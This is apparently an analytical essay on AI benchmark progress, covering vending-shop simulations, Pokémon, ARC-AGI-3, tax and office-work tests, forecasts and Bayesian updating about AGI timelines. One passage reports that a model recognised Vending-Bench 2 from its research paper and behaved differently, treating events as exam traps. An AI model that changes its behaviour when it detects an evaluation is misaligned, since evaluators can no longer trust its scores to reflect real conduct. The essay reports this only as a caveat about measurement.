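The choice of chart makes little difference for xAI, because each Grok model from 4.3 to 4.7 earned more than the one before. Andon Labs calculates that the best Grok result has risen by about $930 a month.

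A model that falls behind on one test can be ahead on another. Opus 5.5 made less money in the shop than Opus 5, but it ranks third of 34 models on Blueprint-Bench 2, where Opus 5 ranks nineteenth. Fable 5.1 did badly in the shop but ranks fifth on Blueprint-Bench 2. The falls in vending balances are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's newer models are worse in general. They do show that a new release may not do better on every long task, which record scores alone don't show.

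Records also tend to overstate how good the best model is. Suppose five models would each average $10,000 over many runs of the shop, and each published average has a standard error of $1,300. The highest published average can be expected to be about $11,500, even though the models are equally good. Because a record can never fall, it stays too high until a better model sets a new one. Carbon's lead of $970 over Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin of error on Astra's result, so it isn't clear that Carbon is the better shopkeeper.

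Predictions based on a few record-holders can be fragile for the same reason. Andon Labs fits separate lines through the records of Chinese and Western models. The Chinese line rises by $1,047 a month and the Western line by $822, and the two are projected to cross in October 2027. But when Andon Labs published this projection, Astra was $7,201 ahead of GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model. Closing that gap at $225 a month, the difference between the two rates, would take 32 months. The analysis also leaves out every model that made a loss.

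Releases differ just as widely on ARC-AGI-3. With the Standard harness, Opus 5 closed 30% of the gap in July and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 7%, although both were among the strongest models that month.

### How the choice of failures affects the rates

Part of the apparent progress since the best-known failures is a return to normal, because a failure usually becomes famous when it is at its worst. Claude's report to the FBI came from one of five runs by the model with the highest average in that test. An ordinary run by the same model would have looked like an improvement.

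Anyone choosing three early failures in late 2026 already knows how they turned out. Pokémon, vending machines and grid puzzles are still worth discussing partly because models improved so much at them. A failure that never changed would attract fewer livestreams and company announcements.

A list of tasks written in advance is less prone to this problem. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence listed ten things AI might do by the end of the year, giving five of them a probability of about 80% and the other five about 20%. By 13 August it counted two of the likelier five as done: playing Pokémon as well as a child and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It described a third, making a simple visual novel, as probably done. It left open whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and no model had yet made a coherent four-minute video from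 a short prompt.

Of the harder five, only writing a publishable mathematics paper had arguably been met. Planned Obsolescence judged that an agent was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, because the job requires reliability and good judgement over a long project with real suppliers. Luna and Mona had trouble with the same things in their shops. The rates for Pokémon and grid puzzles would be a bad guide to how soon agents will overcome these problems.

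Even this list favours AI. Planned Obsolescence notes that it chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for models too. It also had Fable and Sol, two of the models it was assessing, help with the scoring.

Publicity gives companies a reason to work on a particular failure. The Information reports that Hershey took up Pokémon as a way to track Claude's development. Engineers who watch a model fail in one of the game's caves can improve its vision or memory without training it on the game. Those improvements should help with other tasks too, but performance will probably improve first on the tasks that engineers watch.

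Familiarity with a test can also hurt a model's performance. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the research paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It then treated much of what happened as part of an exam, including a supplier's closure, which it took for a possible trap, and customers' complaints, which it took for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods.

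The model was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result, and that its weak memory also contributed. But if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test, its balance is a worse guide to how it would run a real shop, whether the change raises or lowers it.

The samples are also small, with five or six runs for each vending average. Opus 5's margin of error is 3.6 percentage points of the gap, so its 10% could easily be 6% or 14%. Nobody has repeated the tests independently. The balances Epoch AI publishes match Andon Labs' because they come from its leaderboard.

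Finally, researchers replace a test once models do well on it. Five years passed between the release of ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 and o3's score of 88%. Models passed the average tester on ARC-AGI-2 in eleven months, and closed most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months. Some of this may well be a real acceleration, since models were improving faster by the time of the later tests and companies had far more money. But the designers of a new test look for tasks that current models fail, and some of those tasks will be only slightly too hard, so the gap on them can close with the next release or two.

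Replacing tests can also have the opposite effect, making models look hopeless to anyone who looks only at the newest one. ARC-AGI-3 began with a best score of 0.50% because its designers had built it around what models couldn't do. At the same time, the previous test can make models look as if they have little left to improve.

### Forecasts of Claude's win

Forecasts avoid some of these problems, because forecasters must choose the failure before they know the outcome. *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on Metaculus, a site that combines people's predictions, on 11 March 2025, soon after Claude won its third badge. An early version of the page gives a median date of 13 July 2025. Forecasters gave a 50% chance to a date between 12 June and 4 September, and only a 4.9% chance to a date after the end of the year. Claude beat the game in May 2026, ten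 months after the median date.

Only five people had made a forecast at that point, too few to represent the judgement of a crowd. The number later rose to eight, and the estimate on Metaculus moved to some time after 31 December 2025. The question closed on that day, so the new estimate meant only that Claude would not win in time, which was correct.

One of the forecasters gave a partial explanation in a discussion after the win. They had followed the stream closely and regularly updated the others on Claude's progress, and they thought their impressions had made the group too optimistic. If so, the forecasts were not fully independent. It would also have been natural in March 2025 to extrapolate from Claude's recent rapid progress, but its badge count stalled soon afterwards.

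The same forecaster thought the community had done much better with a new version of the question for 2026. From February on, the community had mostly expected a win in May or June, according to a participant's recollection in the discussion after the event. The forecast described there was good, but it was also easier to make, because by February only Victory Road and the final battles remained. The forecasters still had to guess that a model would get through the Victory Road cave within a few months.

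The 2025 forecast looks very different for AI in general. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* stood at 44% at the start of March 2025, with only a handful of traders. Claude was then the only language model known to have got far in the game. The market resolved to "yes" on 12 June.

Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May, with much more help from its harness. If the Metaculus question had covered any language model finishing one of the original games with any harness, the forecasters' median of 13 July would have been ten weeks too late instead of ten months too early. Most of their error came from the extra time one company's models needed with fewer aids.

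Planned Obsolescence's January 2026 forecast was more general than the Metaculus questions. It gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, a model without special training would play Pokémon or a similarly hard game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, using a harness that gave no more help than Hershey's. Planned Obsolescence counted the forecast as met after Opus 4.7's win in May and Fable 5's in June. Fable 5's win is the better evidence because it took 50 hours, while Opus 4.7 took weeks, which a ten-year-old would hardly need. However, nobody has timed a group of children on either game.

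The harder forecast for games was still open in August. Planned Obsolescence had given a 20% chance that a model would win at Slay the Spire 2, a card game, as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The model had to use a general harness and could not have read any guides to the game. Even with a harness built for the game, agents in one project won only six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Planned Obsolescence estimated that, across all ten tasks, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted in January.

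## Engineering gap or persistent limit, and what follows for timelines

People who expect transformative AI soon often argue from results like these. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The well-known failures of 2024 and 2025 closed within a few model releases.
2. Closing them took no new kind of method.
3. The failures that remain are similar to the ones that closed.
4. So the remaining failures will close within a few releases too, and agents will soon be able to do most jobs.

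The claim that agents overcame these failures is mostly right. Claude finished Pokémon Red 15 months after its first public run, the best models passed the average tester on ARC-AGI-2 within 11 months, and the best vending agents stopped losing money in the simulation. "A few releases" slightly understates the number Pokémon took, since six Claude models came between the one that got stuck at three badges and the one that finished the game. Shops that pay real rent are an exception, because Andon Market had still not made a profit in August.

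### The case for engineering gaps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought practical handicaps made models seem much less capable than they were. Models had to answer hard questions without working through them first, had little memory and could not use a computer. He called the removal of such handicaps "unhobbling". He expected it to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague, and thought AGI by 2027 was plausible.

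Developers have since removed many of the handicaps he listed. Models now reason before they answer, use computers and work with much longer histories. The clearest example of how much this can matter is ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning. ARC Prize found that runs with the richer harness were also about 3.7 times as fast, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

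Anthropic takes a similar view of its harnesses and has dropped aids that newer models no longer needed. If most weaknesses disappear this way, a list of things agents can't do will go out of date quickly.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies less on famous failures than on how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer coding tasks. That trend is a better basis for a forecast than three memorable failures, because nobody chose the tasks for their entertainment value. But most are software tasks that a computer can mark, so the trend may not hold for jobs where it is hard to tell good work from bad.

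### Was a new method needed?

In 2024, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked François Chollet why the biggest language model of the following year wouldn't saturate his puzzles. By December, OpenAI's o3 had solved about three quarters of them, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

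According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks the important change in 2024 was test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a problem while working on it. Size doesn't explain the jump, since GPT-4.5, a very large model that didn't reason before answering, still did far worse than people.

The claim that no new method was needed is therefore false if we start from early 2024, before the shift to reasoning. It is probably true of the three failures as they stood in 2025, after that shift. However, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they train their models, and Astra may well include something new.

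The abstract of a talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". This is not necessarily evidence of a lasting limit on agents. It could be true even though scores kept rising, if the gains came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

Even if agents need a new method, the wait will not necessarily be long. A forecaster who thinks they need another idea as important as test-time reasoning still has to estimate how often such ideas arrive. One in the past few years is too few to calculate a rate from, but it is a poor reason to assume that the next will take decades. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex doubted that new ideas were needed, and claimed that tests like Chollet's are usually solved by a model with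 ten times the parameters and ten times the computing. GPT-4.5's result counts against the part about parameters.

### Chollet on adapting to novelty

Chollet is the best-known advocate of the view that models struggle with whatever is new to them. In March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he argued that a true AGI shouldn't need people to guide it through a task that ordinary people can do unaided, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he would nonetheless count any rapid improvement in the scores as real progress towards AGI.

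The improvement came six months later. Chollet had expected a model to saturate the test in about a year, according to a post of his that another commenter quoted in the Hacker News discussion. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI. This is probably the best single piece of testimony for the engineering view, because Chollet designed the test to expose what models lacked.

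But when Chollet gave his estimate, he said the timing would depend on how far companies explicitly targeted the test. In February he had warned that scores would rise fast if they did, as he believed they had with ARC-AGI-2. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle something new.

Astra's other results suggest that its general improvement was modest. Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored only two points higher than Sol on its coding agent index, although Astra used about a third as many tokens.

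Models tend to do either very well or very badly on each of these games, so a modest general improvement could turn failure into success on dozens of them at once, without any special training. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the jump came from this and how much from practice on similar games. Hu's Pokémon test supports Chollet's concern, since Fable 5 got only about a third as far in a game its training data was unlikely to cover, though it did make some progress.

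Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, was more cautious about what Astra had shown. TNW quotes him as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That is a weaker claim than saying models have reached a limit, and the evidence supports it much better.

### Patel on learning from experience

The weakest step in the argument for short timelines is the claim that the remaining failures resemble those that agents have already overcome. Pokémon, the vending simulation and the puzzles were chosen because they are famous, so they are not a representative sample of work.

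These tasks also have fixed rules and a way for the agent to find out whether it has succeeded, which many jobs lack. A Pokémon player whose team faints can try again, but an accountant who gives a client bad advice may not learn about it for years and can't go back and start the tax year over.

Patel described another difference in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and found that they did individual tasks reasonably well but never got better at working for him. He thinks people are useful at work mostly because they pick up context, notice their own mistakes and improve over months, while a model starts each session with the abilities it came with. He compares giving a model written feedback to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student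 notes on what went wrong.

One reply is that good notes can do much of this. Opus 4.6 kept a file of lessons from its failures in Pokémon, and Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by experimenting and recording what happened. Neither model's parameters changed during play.

But those games last for hundreds or thousands of moves, and the lessons fit into a short file. A shop manager has to learn which customers come back and which supplier is always late, often without knowing what will matter. Luna wrote an attendance policy for Andon Market and then lost track of it for months. Better search might fix that problem, but Luna would still need to realise there was something to search for.

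A company could try to avoid the problem by writing everything down for its agents. HANDBOOK.md Agents, a test from the training-data supplier Surge AI, measures how well that works by having agents do office tasks while following a company handbook of about 100 pages. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%. A new employee might not follow every rule either, but would probably learn the important ones after being corrected a few times.

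In his essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts and chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person, for any office work. He therefore expects learning from experience to take years to solve, but he doesn't think it's unsolvable.

### Three tests of tax work

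Doing taxes is a good way to check whether progress on the famous failures carried over to work, because researchers have tested models on several versions of the task.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version, calculation, by giving models all the information they needed to work out simplified US personal tax returns. The best models got fewer than a third right. They misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged people's eligibility for tax benefits.

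Accounting Today responded that tests of this kind measure a model without the system that would normally surround it. TaxCalcBench, for example, doesn't let the model use tax software, so a low score can't show that AI combined with such software would fail. This is a good answer to the errors in tables and arithmetic, which are clearly engineering gaps. It is less convincing for eligibility, because software can apply a rule correctly only if someone has noticed and entered the relevant facts.

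A second version, Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026), consists of questions about tax. The best score is 80.38%, and Vals has stopped running the test on new models because it considers it saturated. Judged by this test alone, models might seem close to doing the job.

DAYJOB: Tax, also from Surge, is much closer to what a tax professional does. Its 50 assignments include 1,789 files in total and cover individuals, partnerships, estates and international tax. The agent must review the client's records, spot issues the client may have missed and produce work that someone could rely on. An attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks on a detailed marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does best, passing 10.8% of its attempts. Astra passes 4.8%, and several other models never pass.

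Surge doesn't list a score for human tax professionals, so its results don't show how much of the gap remains. Sonnet 5.5 would be 12% of the way to matching experienced preparers if they passed 90% of the time under the same rules, but more than a third of the way if they passed only 30%. Surge also has a commercial interest in tests that show where models need more training.

The strict pass mark produces scores that understate the quality of the work, and it can also make later progress look sudden. Suppose an assignment has 40 equally weighted checks, so an agent can fail two and still pass. If the agent gets each check right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 5% of assignments. At 90% per check it passes 22%, and at 95% it passes 68%. The 40 checks are hypothetical, but Vals AI uses between 3 and 89 per question in a test of corporate tax research.

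If errors on each check were independent, a score of 10.8% could therefore come from an agent that is nearly good enough, and a few points of improvement on each check could raise it above 50%. But real errors are not independent. As Vals points out, a mistake in a threshold or a date early in a tax matter carries through to the final answer. A missed issue can then make an agent fail many checks at once, and getting slightly better at the other checks won't make up for that.

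### Other jobs and faster gains

AI agents do less badly on Surge's other tests of office and software work than on its tax test. The scores in the table come from Surge's leaderboards in late 2026.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Best score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Tax | Professional tax assignments | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 4.8% |
| GDP.xlsx | Answer questions from professional spreadsheets | 38.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 22.9% |
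| DAYJOB: Finance | Long tasks in banking, credit, investing and company finance | 42.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 37.3% |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Clinical, insurance, pharmacy and compliance work | 48.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 28.4% |
| sudo L7 | Software tasks that need a senior engineer's judgement | 50.6% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 31.1% |
| CoreCraft | Tasks inside a simulated start-up | 77.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) | — |

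Models still do better on exams than on jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score on Surge's test of research mathematics, 83.2%, but it scores 4.4% on DAYJOB: Healthcare. In 2025, models did well on expert science questions but struggled with a children's game. Both the tasks they do well on and the tasks they fail have become much harder since then.

The newer models do far better at some of this work than the models they replaced:

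| Older and newer model | DAYJOB: Healthcare | DAYJOB: Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | 22% to 48.3% | 23.8% to 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 11.2% to 31.2% | 18.3% to 36.5% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 | 14.8% to 27.6% | 21% to 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 4.4% to 7.2% | 11.8% to 19.5% |

The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, released about two months apart, is the best evidence that agents can stop failing at office work as quickly as they stopped failing at games. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since companies can train agents in simulated offices much as they can train them on invented puzzles. But practice on realistic office work is more likely to be useful than practice on puzzles, because customers want agents to do that work.

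A second set of job-like tests shows a similar rise. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from assignments that working professionals had done, to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The leading agents completed only about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran its own test and may have used a different setup or scoring method.

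OpenAI reports that Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps, and completes 72.6% of the tasks on a computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for Sol. Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the computer-use test instead of 75. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On these figures, Astra is some way short of that, but the gap is shrinking fast.

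### Did the famous failures predict any of this?

Eight models have results on both Vending-Bench 2 and DAYJOB: Finance. If success in the simulated shop predicted success at office work well, the two tests should rank the models similarly. The rank correlation is −0.07, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For healthcare it is −0.24. With eight models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

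Anthropic's models account for much of the disagreement between the tests. Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 in the shop but nearly doubled its score in finance. Fable 5.1 had one of the worst recent vending balances, yet it beats Opus 5 in both finance and healthcare. The tests show the same trend over longer periods, because nearly everything has improved since 2025, but an employer choosing among this year's models would get different answers from different tests.

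The ARC-AGI-3 games do better, although on even less evidence. Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all have scores with the Standard harness, and they rank in that order on the games, in finance and in healthcare. Three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The agreement is also clearly incomplete, since Astra ranks only sixth in taxes.

The Pokémon results are harder to check because each model has so few runs, but they suggested that an agent will often finish most of a job and then get stuck on whatever it does worst. Vendo's lost orders and the missed issues that DAYJOB: Tax tests for are examples. It is more useful for an employer to know which part of a job an agent will get stuck on than to know only that it will get stuck.

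### Karpathy and Marcus on reliability

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer vision work on self-driving cars, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He expects agents to become reliable slowly. At Tesla, he found that each "nine" of reliability took about the same work, so getting from 90% to 99% was about as hard as getting from 99% to 99.9%. A demonstration that works nine times in ten can therefore be years away from a product.

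Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show part of this gap. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% time horizon, read from the same curve, is much shorter.

In November 2025, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of up to 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success and 27 minutes with 80% success. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released a few days earlier, were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 could thus complete much longer tasks half the time, but not 80% of the time. The estimates are uncertain, and the range for Opus 4.5's 50% figure runs from under two hours to over twenty. Newer models can do much longer tasks,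 so the relation between the two lengths matters more here than the lengths themselves.

That relation is also evidence about why agents fail. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* would be 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% time horizon. With *h* at 289 minutes, it would succeed 80% of the time on 93-minute tasks. METR's figure for 80% success was 27 minutes, less than a third of that. So task length explains only some of the failures, and the model must also have failed at some fairly short tasks that were hard for other reasons.

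Karpathy's objection can be turned into a rough delay. The 80% length would need about 3.4 doublings to grow from 27 minutes to the 50% length of 289. Published estimates of the doubling time range from about four months to seven. At that speed, the 80% length will reach any given task about 14 to 24 months after the 50% length does. Getting from 80% to 99% would take another 4.5 doublings if the risk per minute is constant, or 18 to 31 months more. The total delay is between two and a half and five years, which matters a great deal for a forecast but is well short of a permanent limit. Karpathy might reply that growth will slow down, or that the last few failures will be harder to eliminate than the constant-risk formula assumes.

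An agent can be dependable much sooner when its work is easy to check. If it succeeds 80% of the time and a check catches every failure, three independent attempts give a 99.2% chance of at least one success. Programmers can retry this way because they can run tests on their code. A professional could review an agent's tax work, but if that means going through all the client's files again, the agent saves little time.

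Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks their unreliability has a deeper cause. In his account, they learn statistical patterns in text and have no dependable model of the facts, so they make confident false statements and break down in unfamiliar situations. He has long argued that developers should combine language models with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs.

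False statements are still a problem. TNW reports that OpenAI put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% in its launch post, though the post showed 2% for part of the day. If 4.2% is the share of answers that contain a false claim, and errors are independent, a job that needs 20 correct answers in a row would fail 58% of the time. The failure rate can be lower if the agent checks its sources, or higher if it builds on its own mistakes.

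Models have begun to use symbols and rules, which answers Marcus's objection about them. Astra wrote programs to simulate the ARC-AGI-3 games when it was allowed to run code. Marcus argued in 2025 that the success of models with such tools vindicated the hybrid approach he had recommended. He may be right, but that makes his objection a weaker reason to expect a long delay. Even if language models did have this limit, developers got round part of it by giving them a standard programming tool.

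### How far to move a forecast

The record is strong evidence against anyone who points to a particular failure and calls it permanent. It is much weaker evidence about when agents will be able to do most jobs. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a claim after some evidence comes in, shows why the same facts can have such different effects:

new probability = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

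The evidence here is how much all three famous failures had shrunk by late 2026. Then *p* is the probability of the claim before seeing that evidence, *a* is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance if the claim is false. **All these probabilities are invented for illustration.**

| Claim | Before | Chance of this record if the claim is true | Chance of this record if it is false | After |
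|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous failures usually survive two years of new models | 60% | 5% | 60% | 11% |
| Agents will do most office jobs without supervision by the end of 2029 | 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% |

The forecaster's probability that famous failures usually last falls from 60% to 11%, calculated as 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6). It falls this far because the forecaster gives only a 5% chance of seeing three failures shrink this much if failures usually last, compared with 60% if they don't.

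The forecast about jobs rises by only nine points, because models could easily have mastered a game, a simulated shop and a set of puzzles even if they need another ten years to master most office work.

Choosing the failures with hindsight weakens both results. If someone picked these three only because models had improved at them, the chance of seeing improvement would be 100% whether or not either claim was true, and neither probability should move. Hindsight probably explains only part of the choice, since all three failures were well known before anyone knew how they would turn out. To allow for that part, we can raise the chance of seeing improvement to 30% if the claim about famous failures is true and 90% if it is false. The probability of that claim then falls from 60% to 33% instead of 11%, which is still a large fall.

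The job-like tests can move the forecast about jobs more than the games do. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 39% probability that agents will do most office jobs by the end of 2029. If a best score of 10.8% on DAYJOB: Tax in late 2026 has a 40% chance if they will and a 70% chance if they won't, that score lowers the probability to 27%. The forecaster then learns how quickly scores rose in finance and healthcare. If that rise has a 70% chance if agents will do most office jobs by then and a 45% chance if they won't, the probability goes back up to 36%. A forecaster who suspects that the gains came mostly from practice on similar tests might consider the rise equally likely either way, and would stay at 27%.
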